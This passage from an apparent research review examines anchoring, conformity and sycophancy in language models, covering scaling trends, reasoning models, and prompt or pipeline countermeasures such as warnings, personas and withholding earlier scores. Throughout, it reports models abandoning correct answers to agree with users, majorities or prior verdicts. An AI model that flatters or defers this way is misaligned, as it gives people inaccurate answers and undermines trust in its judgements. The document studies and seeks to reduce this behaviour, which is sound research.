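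A model that could read in both directions would also see the anchor and could be influenced by it in the same way, so the argument does not depend on causal masking. Masking is more relevant to the order of information, since early tokens can affect the processing of everything after them. Wu and colleagues tested this by placing the anchor in each of eight positions in an eight-sentence passage, and found that earlier anchors had more influence. The finding may not extend to other kinds of anchor, because Temkit's earlier verdicts had about the same effect at the beginning and end of a long conversation.

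The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, all several generations old by late 2026. Anchoring rates for the six models reported individually were between 38 and 51 percent, which shows that anchoring was common in those models but not that it was inevitable. In Bose's results for gpt-oss-120b, anchors typically did not affect the model's answers about facts it had learned. Since that model also processes text in order, this is hard to reconcile with any large unavoidable minimum of anchoring.

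### Whether numbers and majorities work the same way

Interpretability research on conformity is at an earlier stage, and its two main results seem to conflict. Bito and colleagues used their banana-or-apple vote to look for separate traces of normative and informational influence in Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the hidden state just before the model voted and calculated how it changed when the ballot was public rather than secret, and how it changed when the model's colleagues had inspected the room rather than not. Up to about layer 25, the two changes pointed in different directions. They became much more similar in the last five layers, presumably because both led to the same vote.

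This could mean that the model represents the two kinds of influence differently, or it could reflect only the content of the prompts. One pair differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about wall colour and lighting, and the early layers would probably respond differently to any two such sentences. Comparing two differently worded announcements of a public ballot would help test this. If those also produced different directions, the original difference would be weak evidence about social influence. The analysis covers only one scenario, and Bito and colleagues describe it as ongoing.

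Zhang and Chen conclude instead that pressure from a user and pressure from a group share a single "compliance subspace". In their three smaller models, both kinds of pressure moved the hidden states in broadly similar directions on a two-dimensional plot. The similarity was weakest in InternLM3, where user pressure moved the states mainly along one axis and group pressure mainly along the other. Like Bito and colleagues, Zhang and Chen measured the hidden states just before the answer, so some of the similarity may come from the answer the model was about to give.

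They also report that a model complies when the social signal, defined as the rise in the wrong answer's logit under pressure, exceeds the right answer's original lead. Fitted versions of this rule classified between 73 and 90 percent of cases correctly. But the rule is mostly arithmetic. If the right answer's logit stays the same, the wrong answer overtakes it exactly when the wrong answer's logit rises by more than the original lead. The same rule would hold if an irrelevant number caused the rise, so the fit is not evidence of a special social mechanism.

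Across 15 models, those that gave way to a user more often also tended to give way to a group more often. The relationship explained 31 percent of the variation between models, so the two tendencies overlap but are far from identical.

The link with confidence appears for both numbers and majorities, but almost any process that shifts odds would produce it. Other evidence suggests that different anchors can work in different ways. The slot machine's number has no meaning for the question, so its effect probably comes from the number itself. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' probe of GPT-4.1, by contrast, four different failing scores had almost the same effect, which looks more like an inference from the fact of failure. A list of identical answers could work in either of these ways, or through repetition alone. When Zhu and colleagues examined one question on which Llama 3 8B conformed, the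 model's attention was concentrated on the repeated letter. But attention alone doesn't prove that the repetition caused the answer, and one question is very little evidence.

None of these studies has used the same model to test directly whether numbers and majorities act through the same pathway. Researchers could find the connections that carry the slot machine's number, then restore only those in a prompt where seven participants give a wrong answer. If the model returned to its original answer, the two kinds of anchor would share a pathway. If it still followed the majority, they would depend at least partly on different ones.

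## Whether larger models and reasoning models resist more

On questions with a right answer, larger models are usually better at keeping to it than smaller models from the same family. There are many exceptions, and much of the advantage seems to come from larger models being more confident in their answers. On questions with no right answer, larger models have sometimes followed others' judgements more than smaller models have. There is little good evidence that reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning before answering, are harder to sway than similar models without that training.

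### Early evidence that sycophancy grows with size

Perez and colleagues (2022) found that, among Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones repeated a user's stated opinion more often. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Each prompt described a user with views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question on that subject. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 percent between the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10 percent between 62 and 540 billion. Instruction tuning also increased agreement, by 26 percent in the smallest model.

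These questions have no right answer, so siding with the user did not require a model to abandon a correct one. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at identifying the option that matches the user's opinion. If so, the trend partly reflects comprehension, because a model that cannot work out which option the user would choose can agree only by chance.

All but the smallest of PaLM's instruction-tuned versions rejected plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, nearly every time when the user gave no opinion. But when the user was a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too. Wei and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, so training may already have mattered more than size.

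Later findings conflict. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) cites two studies in which larger or more accurate models resisted false claims better, and another in which larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations for an answer. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) found no clear link between size and resistance on science questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted misleading users better than a 72-billion-parameter one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models held out longer against a user who kept disagreeing.

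A weak model can also look resistant because it is incompetent. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 percent of cases and the much older GPT-3.5 in none, although GPT-3.5 followed 24 to 32 percent of hints on an easier set. The paper attributes this to the ability that following a wrong hint requires, since the model must construct a plausible route from its calculation to the wrong value. GPT-3.5 also solved only 43 percent of the hard problems, compared with 76 percent for GPT-5.1, so many of its calculations probably ended at a wrong number other than the hinted one.

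### Comparisons on questions with right answers

Weng and colleagues made some of the clearest comparisons because they compared model sizes within a single release of a model family. When six agents all gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2 7B abandoned 95.3 percent of its right answers and Qwen2 72B abandoned 28.9 percent. The rate fell from 61.1 to 14.7 percent between Llama 3 8B and 70B, and from 35.3 to 9.2 percent between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Llama 3.1 405B did not improve on the 70B model, abandoning 10.0 percent.

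The larger models were also less likely to follow a majority that was right. Llama 3 8B corrected 70.9 percent of its mistakes when all six agents gave the right answer, but the 70B version corrected only 35.9 percent. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 32.3 percent at 8B to 12.0 percent at 70B, then rose to 29.0 percent at 405B. The questions that a larger model gets wrong are presumably harder, which complicates the comparison. Still, the larger models may seem to have better judgement partly because they are generally reluctant to change an answer.

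Model size made less difference when the other agents had a record of wrong answers but were now right. At both sizes, Qwen2 switched to a wrong answer on about 30 percent of the questions it had initially got right, and Llama 3 did so on about 70 percent. Only Llama 3.1 improved with size, with the rate falling from 91.2 percent at 8B to 43.2 percent at 405B.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with users' opinions. Larger models kept right answers more reliably, but size had no consistent effect on self-correction. Larger models dropped wrong answers mainly when the user suggested the right one. They also tended to become more confident after abandoning a right answer, so users could not detect the mistake from the model's confidence.

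Among the 12 open-weight models that Soffer and colleagues tested, the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed by far the most. On eight of the nine tasks, average conformity was 27.8 percent for the two smallest models (much of it due to Llama 3.2 3B), 10.4 percent for the six with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 7.1 percent for the four largest. The correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which is not significant with only 12 models. It strengthened to −0.78 and became significant when the prompt told the models to explain their reasoning. But without that instruction, the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, conformed at least 32 percent of the time on the difficult exam questions of MMLU-Pro.

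The broadest comparison of numerical anchoring comes from Huang and colleagues. They found anchoring on 60.5 percent of usable questions for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 57.1 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 27.3 percent for GPT-4o. But four models of almost equal size ranged from 34.7 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) to 51.1 percent (Mistral 7B), a wider spread than the gap between GPT-4o mini (37.0 percent) and GPT-4o.

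The Llama judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested show no steady trend with size. When the prompt included a failing earlier score, the standardised effects were 0.71 at 3 billion parameters, 0.02 at 8 billion and 0.09 at 70 billion. The standardised effect is the change in average score divided by the typical spread of scores, so a model whose scores vary little can have a large effect from a small change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell nearly three times as far as Llama 3.2 3B's, but its standardised effect was smaller, at 0.44.

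The six frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested all conformed, but by very different amounts. With ten participants, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted more than twice as far as Claude Opus 5.5 between words it already used. Averaged across individual questions, GPT-6 Sol shifted 68 points and GPT-6 Luna shifted 36. The companies do not publish these models' sizes, so the differences cannot be attributed to size. The results show that very capable models can still be easy to sway when both answers are acceptable.

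The table summarises the evidence. "Same family" means that the study compares different sizes within a family.

| Study | Models | Judgement shown | Larger models | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 8 to 540 billion parameters | User's opinion on questions with no right answer | Followed it more | Yes |
| De Marez and colleagues | 56 open-weight models, 0.3 to 32 billion | Wrong answers endorsed by users, experts or a majority | Resisted more if instruction-tuned; no clear trend in base models | Yes |
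| Weng and colleagues | Qwen2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 7 to 405 billion | Unanimous wrong majority | Resisted more, up to about 70 billion | Yes |
| Soffer and colleagues | 12 open-weight models, 3 to 72 billion | Unanimous wrong majority | Tended to resist more, but not significantly | Mixed |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 models, from 0.5 billion upward | Stray numbers | Generally showed less anchoring | Mixed |
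| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Several families, including Qwen | User's right or wrong opinion | Kept right answers more; no trend in self-correction | Mixed |
| *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* | Several open-weight and proprietary models | Repeated disagreement from a user | Resisted more | Mixed |
| *Sycophancy under Pressure* | Qwen 32B and 72B; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Misleading user | Resisted less in both pairs | Yes |
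| *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* | GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 | Wrong hint on hard mathematics | The stronger model followed it more | Different generations |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | Failing earlier score | No steady trend | Yes, but three different releases |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Six frontier models | Majority for another acceptable word | All conformed; sizes unknown | No test of size |

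### What else changes with size

Larger models generally know more. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, model size correlated at 0.95 with accuracy without other participants. They conclude that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. However, average accuracy did not significantly predict conformity across the 12 models (correlation −0.45), so the evidence for this conclusion is mostly that each model tended to conform more on harder tasks. They also cite an experiment on models that process images, in which larger models conformed less than small ones on simple tasks but were just as vulnerable on tasks at the limit of their abilities.

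Two models that both start with the right answer can have different flip rates even when a false claim shifts them equally, because one was more confident to begin with. De Marez and colleagues measured this confidence as a truth margin, the logarithm of the odds of the right answer over a wrong one. Suppose a small model has a margin of 3, which makes the right answer about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, and a larger model has a margin of 6. A user's false claim that lowers both margins by 4 will flip the small model's answer, but the larger model will still favour the right answer by a margin of 2.

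De Marez and colleagues measured the margin and the movement separately in 56 open-weight models from six families. They paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one and kept the pairs on which the model favoured the right answer. They then added a sentence such as an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer. Between the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models in a family, the margin grew by a median of 7.68, while the movement toward the wrong answer shrank by 1.44. Larger base models also had higher margins, by 2.88, but moved 0.85 further toward the wrong answer.

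Most of the advantage of the larger instruction-tuned models therefore came from stronger initial preferences. A strong preference helps only when it is right. Owusu and Feldman found that confidently wrong models also resist irrelevant numbers, and a larger model may be just as hard to correct when it is firmly mistaken. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could also make it easier to sway.

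Instruction tuning affects small and large models differently, so a size trend measured only in tuned models reflects both size and the effect of tuning at each size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using each model's flip rate under the most damaging kind of pressure. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

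Resistance also depends on the form of pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five lines of models from base model to release. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but the models mostly did not drop a stated answer after a user objected until they had been trained further. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. If larger models behave the same way, their extra confidence may protect them from a claim in the question but not from an objection later in the conversation.

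Some of the larger model's apparent advantage in Huang and colleagues' results may come from less noisy answers. Llama 3.1 8B was anchored on 38.3 percent of the two-step questions and GPT-4o on 36.7 percent, a difference of one question in 60. Nearly all of GPT-4o's advantage came from the slot-machine questions, where Llama was at 29.0 percent and GPT-4o at 12.8 percent. Erratic answers also raise the anchoring measure on those questions, so GPT-4o may have resisted the irrelevant numbers better, or it may just have answered more consistently.

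### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

A user of a reasoning model can often set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. If reasoning corrects a first impression, models that reason more should be less biased. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 12,350 calls to seven models from four families.

The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to produce the bias, and the model chose an option on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the change in the average choice between the two versions, as a share of the scale's range. A shift from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale scores 0.2.

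Kraishan requested budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many the models used. The table shows the average per call.

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within a token limit and used more tokens as the limit rose. The service that Kraishan used converted GPT-5.1's budgets into an effort setting, so the three positive budgets produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a budget of zero and often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. A study that recorded only the requested budgets would have treated every larger budget as an increase in reasoning.

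Kraishan compared Claude and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 each with a non-reasoning model from the same family, which may differ in other ways. Average bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher with reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Because the interval includes zero, this does not show that reasoning increases bias, but it makes a large reduction in the average across these scenarios unlikely. Bias did not reliably fall in any model as it used more tokens.

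That average is weak evidence about anchoring, which supplied only five of the 30 scenarios. In most of the others, the models moved in the opposite direction from people, which the measure also counts as bias. The largest average reversal was on loss aversion, and Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who cared only about expected value would choose the same way. Reasoning that produced more such choices would raise the bias score without necessarily making the decisions worse.

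For anchoring alone, all seven models moved toward the anchor, by an average of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The thinking version of Qwen3 moved least (0.11) and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning moved most (0.20). This difference is consistent with a small benefit from reasoning, but the two models come from different model families.

Huang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models because the two they tested had the lowest rates of anchoring. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 22 of 100 questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 of 100, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher, at 27 of 99. On the slot-machine questions, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored slightly more often than GPT-4o. The study did not test non-reasoning versions of either reasoning model, so better knowledge rather than reasoning could explain the lower rates.

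The two studies also used different kinds of task. Many of Huang and colleagues' questions have factual answers, which reasoning may help a model recall or work out. Kraishan's scenarios require a judgement, and more reasoning may not reveal anything that would reduce the anchor's influence. Both results can be right, because reasoning may improve a model's estimate of a known quantity without giving it a reliable way to choose a point on a scale.

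Huang and colleagues also had a language model check DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for mentions of the anchor. It found fewer mentions on questions that showed little anchoring, which Huang and colleagues interpret as other information diluting the anchor's effect. DeepSeek-R1 could equally be mentioning the anchor more when it has little other knowledge of the subject, in which case that lack of knowledge would cause both the mentions and the anchoring.

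Reasoning models have done better in some tests of sycophancy. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini consistently resisted users better than non-reasoning models. In debates, o3-mini almost never changed its stance, though a model that holds its stance is not necessarily right. *Sycophancy under Pressure* tested models on questions with right answers and also reports that those with stronger reasoning often resisted better than others in their family.

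Kraishan's five anchoring scenarios could have missed a real benefit of this kind. With only five, a standard test finds a significant difference only if the average change is at least 1.24 times as large as the typical variation between scenarios. A simpler test that counts how many scenarios improved cannot reach the usual 5 percent threshold, because all five would change in the same direction by chance 6.25 percent of the time. For example, an instruction to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the reduction fell just short of significance. The experiment also covers only fairly short reasoning, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so much longer reasoning might still help.

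## Prompts meant to counter the pull

The simplest countermeasure is to add a sentence or two to the prompt, and researchers have tried more than a dozen such additions. Some tell the model to ignore the anchor. Others ask it to reason before answering, to repeat the anchor, or to consider a second opinion that differs from the anchor. No prompt has worked in every test, and several made the pull stronger.

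### Instructions to ignore the anchor

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tested a direct instruction to ignore the anchor, using 12 questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon. Each prompt contained a relevant fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature, and a low or high prediction from a named player. In the "ignore" version, they told the model that the hints included an expert's answer and added "please ignore it when you are answering the question". GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

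The table includes three other instructions that Lou and Sun tested on the same questions. Each figure is the gap between the average answers after the two predictions, divided by the gap between the predictions, and averaged over the 12 questions. It is like an anchoring index, but uses means instead of medians.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.89 | 0.88 |
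| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect on the answer | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The instruction to ignore the prediction made no difference to GPT-4, and GPT-4o followed the predictions more closely with the instruction than without it. The user had asked the model to leave the prediction out, even though an expert's prediction is reasonable evidence about the weather. The prompt's wording may have weakened the instruction, because it called the player an expert, which the hint had not done, and still asked for a guess "based on the provided information". The prompt also asked the model to state its principles first, so the result does not isolate the effect of the word "ignore".

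Kapetanovic and colleagues gave LLM judges a more emphatic warning, telling them to use only the scoring guide and to "disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". The warning ended "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." They tested this warning and a chain-of-thought prompt on GPT-4.1 with the summary about relativity. For each prompt, the judge scored the summary 100 times without a prior score and 100 times with each of four failing prior scores. The table's two middle columns come from the straight line that best fits the results.

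| Prompt | No prior score | After a prior of 1.0 | After a prior of 3.9 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.42 | 4.20 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.05 | 4.03 | −0.46 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.08 | 4.55 | −0.63 |

With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, and a 1.0 lowered the judge's score about as much as a 3.9 did. But the average fall was 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 under the standard prompt. The slope of the judge's score against the prior score compares only prompts that contain a prior score, while the average change compares those prompts with the control condition. If every failing prior score lowers the judge's score by half a point, the slope is zero even though the average fall is half a point. An anchoring index would be close to zero here and would make the warning look completely successful.

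The warning may have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the earlier number but not from lowering its score because the text had been rejected. Coarse marking could also explain the result. Under the warning, the average without a prior score was exactly 4.5, so the judge may have given 4.5 nearly every time. If it marks in half points and usually dropped to 4.0 after a failing score, a small difference between the effects of a prior score of 1.0 and one of 3.9 would not show.

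The warning also raised the score in the control condition, where there was no metadata to disregard. When the judge was shown a prior score, the warning raised the summary's average from 3.82 to 4.04, closer to its original 4.25. A developer who looked only at resubmitted work would see an improvement, but the judge would still score that work lower than if it were submitted for the first time.

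The same warning worked much better on the marketing messages, where GPT-4.1 was shown either a real mistake by the old classifier (222 messages) or a random wrong label (219). The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 classified correctly.

| Prompt | Right without a label | Right with a wrong label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |
| Chain of thought | 231 | 187 | 44 |

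The warning removed the accuracy loss on messages with random labels. GPT-4.1 got 74.4 percent of these messages right with and without the label, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The remaining loss came from the classifier's real mistakes, where the label still reduced the share corrected from 29.7 to 22.5 percent, presumably because real mistakes are more convincing than random ones.

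The warning may stop a model from copying an earlier verdict but not from reacting to the fact of a rejection, which would explain the results for both scores and labels. Copying had been most of the problem with the labels. This interpretation is based on one summary and one set of messages, both judged by GPT-4.1. The same warning might reduce accuracy if the classifier is usually right. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt where the workflow allows it.

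### Reasoning before answering

The chain-of-thought prompt told GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion in the scoring guide separately, with evidence, and to base the score only on that analysis. This made the average drop in score almost half as large again. A prior score of 1.0 lowered the summary's score by about 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 under the standard prompt. Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 classify more of the marketing messages correctly, but a wrong label reduced its accuracy as much as it did without reasoning.

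Reasoning had the opposite effect and reduced conformity. Soffer and colleagues first told their 12 models to reply with a letter and no explanation, then repeated the experiment with the instruction "State your answer clearly with your reasoning." The models then adopted the majority's wrong answer 6.7 percent of the time, down from 13.3 percent. Group labels also mattered less. When the model's own group was wrong and one member of the other group was right, reasoning reduced conformity from 21.4 to 8.0 percent.

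The most likely explanation for the split is that reasoning helps when a model can use it to reach an answer independently. A model can work through a logic puzzle and arrive at B regardless of what seven participants chose, but it cannot derive the quality of a summary in the same way. A model judging a summary after seeing a score of 1.0 may find more faults under every criterion and then add them up, much as selective accessibility would predict in people.

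Some other results fit this explanation. Step-by-step reasoning did not help GPT-4 or GPT-4o with forecasts, which the models could not work out from the prompt. On Huang and Zhang's counter problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reached the right answer once an objection led it to redo the calculation. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, by giving one model a range of tasks from arithmetic to style, with and without reasoning. The experiments on judges and on conformity used different models, anchors and measures, and the larger fall in scores comes from a single summary.

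The conformity result may also have a simpler cause. A model that may write only a letter has just read seven lines that end in C, and another C continues the pattern. Any text between the list and the answer would interrupt that pattern. Researchers could test this by having the model write irrelevant text of the same length before it answers. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought prompts also make models less willing to accept a majority that is right.

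Huang and colleagues designed a two-phase prompt to make a model think about the quantity before it relies on the anchor. After the usual conversation, they tell the model to "identify your independent criteria for the answer to this question" and to consider how it would make the assessment without a reference value. The model has up to 128 tokens for this. In a final message, they ask for "a more accurate answer based on your previous thoughts". With this prompt, the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7 to 24.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 40.0 to 40.8 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

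These totals combine two effects. The next table separates the two-step questions from the slot-machine questions and includes three simpler prompts. The figures are percentages of questions that showed anchoring.

| Added prompt | Llama, two-step | Llama, slot machine | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| "Think cautiously" | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
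| Background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| "Rethink the above answer" | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Independent criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

Setting criteria first reduced anchoring on the two-step questions in both models, and halved it in Llama. Qwen did not improve overall because it did worse on the slot-machine questions. The prompt to rethink the answer also asked for a more accurate one but set no criteria. It barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse on the two-step questions, which suggests the benefit came from the criteria rather than from another attempt.

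All four prompts increased measured anchoring on the slot-machine questions in both models. Some of the increase may be noise, because a prompt that makes answers more variable also raises the relative error. The background facts may have created a separate problem by adding numbers to the prompt. For example, for a question about how many pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away, the background fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households.

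### Independent personas and second looks

A developer can also use the system prompt to describe the model as an independent thinker. Weng and colleagues replaced "You are a helpful assistant" with three versions that encouraged independent thinking. They measured independence as the share of initially correct answers that the model kept under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. With the new prompts, this share rose from 28.6 to 40.0 percent for Llama 3 70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 percent for Qwen2 72B.

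The personas also made both models less likely to accept a correction when all six agents were right, so some of the added independence was a general tendency to follow others less, whether or not they were right. Weng and colleagues note that a prompt has to encourage critical thinking without making the model too suspicious, and that one wording is unlikely to suit every model.

A follow-up message asking the model to double-check its answer worked far better than the personas for Llama 3 70B, raising its independence to 68.5 percent. The model abandoned 22.8 percent of its right answers under Trust, down from 44.4, and 35.2 percent under Doubt, down from 69.9.

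Qwen2 72B also improved under Doubt and when the agents were wrong from the start. But under Trust, the share of right answers it abandoned rose from 30.5 to 45.0 percent. Weng and colleagues found that on reflection it often switched from its original answer to the majority's. This risk is predictable because a request to double-check leaves the majority's answer in view and doesn't indicate which answer to doubt. When the agents have been right five times in a row, a model that looks again may reasonably treat its own answer as the mistake.

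### Restating the anchor

In October 2026, Kraishan tested a different kind of prompt, using one added line to instruct seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, though the result was just short of significance (p = .057).

Restating the numbers reduced the average pull only slightly, by about a tenth, or 0.15 steps on an 11-point scale. The pull fell in five of the seven models and clearly rose in DeepSeek-V3.

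It is unclear why repeating an anchor would weaken it. Writing the number out might help a model identify it as coming from the prompt, but it also makes the number appear a second time, just before the answer. The instruction was to repeat every number, so the benefit could equally come from repeating the useful ones. Testing one instruction to repeat only the anchor and another to repeat only the other numbers would separate these possibilities.

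### Adding a second anchor

Some prompts keep the anchor and add something that favours a different answer. Lou and Sun showed GPT-4 both the low and the high prediction, hoping that neither would dominate. On eight of the 12 questions, its answers were then very close to those it gave without any prediction, but on the other four they remained far from them.

The weighting rule for estimates explains how this could happen. Suppose a judge's own estimate is 1,200 fjords and both anchors come from sources that are as reliable as the judge. If the three errors are independent, the best combined estimate is the plain average:

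combined estimate = (own estimate + low anchor + high anchor) ÷ 3

With anchors of 500 and 2,500, the result is 1,400. That is much closer to the judge's own estimate of 1,200 than the 850 or 1,850 it would reach after seeing only one of them. But the pair still moves the estimate two thirds of the way toward 1,500, the midpoint of the two anchors. The movement disappears only when the midpoint equals the judge's own estimate. A pair of 2,000 and 3,000 would give about 2,070, which is further off than the 1,850 produced by a single anchor of 2,500.

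In Lou and Sun's four failures, both predictions moved the answer in the same direction. On one question, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it averaged 9 after one prediction and 11.7 after the other. It averaged 10 when it saw both together. On another question, its answer rose from 234,700 without a prediction to 453,543 with both, almost exactly halfway between its averages after each prediction alone.

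In most of the eight successes, the halfway point was already near the original answer, so it is unclear whether the pair removed the pull or balanced it. One question is more informative because the single predictions led to averages of 2,695 and 3,738, which are not evenly spaced around the original answer of 3,078. GPT-4 still returned to 3,078 when it saw both. It had given that answer all 30 times without a prediction, so it may have been repeating the fact supplied with the question, which could look like the safest choice when two predictions conflict.

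To use this method, a developer would have to place the two anchors evenly around the right answer, and so would need to know roughly what it is. Two opposing estimates from real sources are easier to defend, because their midpoint is some evidence of the right answer.

### Dissent and summaries

Zhu and colleagues tried to weaken the majority's influence by adding a "devil's advocate", an extra participant who gave a different wrong answer. This reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The effect was weaker in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with.

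The same idea reduced sycophancy in Llama 3 8B. The test started with trivia questions that the model had answered correctly, such as the Latin term for "word for word" (verbatim). The user then wrote that the answer must be "Literalis" or, in the devil's advocate version, "Literalis or Fidelis". Adding a second wrong answer reduced sycophantic replies from 63.2 to 41.4 percent in the base model and from 25.2 to 12.4 percent in the instruction-tuned model. Correct answers rose by 21 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

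This may have little to do with dissent. A user who offers two possible answers is less sure than one who insists on a single answer, so a sound judge would give each answer less weight. The test also used only wrong suggestions. If the user's first suggestion had been right, the extra wrong answer might have led the model away from it.

Zhu and colleagues' other method, question distillation, shortens the prompt by replacing six lines that each choose B with a statement from the experiment's organiser that "All participants before you have chosen" B. This substantially reduced conformity across the settings they tested. The summary also led Llama 3 8B to the right answer on the question where its attention had concentrated on the repeated letter.

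The summary contains the same evidence as the list, including that everyone agreed, and the prompt still gives the number of participants. A judge who responded only to the evidence would react to both versions the same way, so the difference suggests that some conformity comes from repetition alone. Question distillation is easier to justify than a persona that distrusts everyone, because it need not hide or misrepresent anyone's opinion. Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the method also makes models less likely to follow a correct majority.

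### Asking for several estimates

Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates in one answer instead of a single number, which might make them consider values other than the anchor. When the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random generator, this reduced Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

With Jhang's anchors, an index of 0.34 means that answers after the high number were still about 32 percent higher than answers after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference grew from about 3 to 18 percent, which took the model from well below Jhang's threshold for an important effect to twice it.

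One mechanism could account for both changes. A request for five values forces Qwen3-8B to give some numbers other than the anchor. It also forces a model like gpt-oss-120b, which already has a good answer, to give four more values, and the anchor is an easy one to include. If the model gives the anchor a fifth of the weight, its average moves a fifth of the way toward it. Jhang's averages alone do not confirm this mechanism, but the individual estimates could. If it is correct, the anchor or values close to it should appear among those estimates more often than in the control condition.

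## Withholding the earlier judgement and training models to disregard it

Withholding an earlier judgement is more dependable than instructing the model to ignore it, because a model cannot be influenced by a judgement it never receives. However, withholding the judgement also removes any useful information it contained. Training a model to disregard such judgements has a similar drawback, since the model may also disregard good advice, and this is harder to reverse.

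### Keeping the judgement out of the prompt

The simplest method is for the software to delete earlier scores, labels and attempt numbers before sending a text to the judge. The prompt then matches the control condition, so a resubmitted text gets the score it would have got on first submission. Developers should delete the revision note too, since Kapetanovic and colleagues found that this note alone lowered GPT-4.1's score on one text. The judge also needs a fresh conversation, because the old one contains its earlier verdict. Comments in ordinary prose are harder to remove, because a remark such as "this still falls short" reveals a failing score without giving a number.

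When several models work on the same question, developers can have each one answer in a separate conversation and collect every answer before sharing any. A program then counts or weighs the answers. Suppose five models are each right 70 percent of the time on a two-option question. If they answer in turn and the last four copy the first, the group is right 70 percent of the time. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time, though overlapping errors would reduce the gain. If the models then discuss the question, a model that can see its own first answer is less likely to change it, whether that answer is right or wrong.

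### Asking a copy that has not seen it

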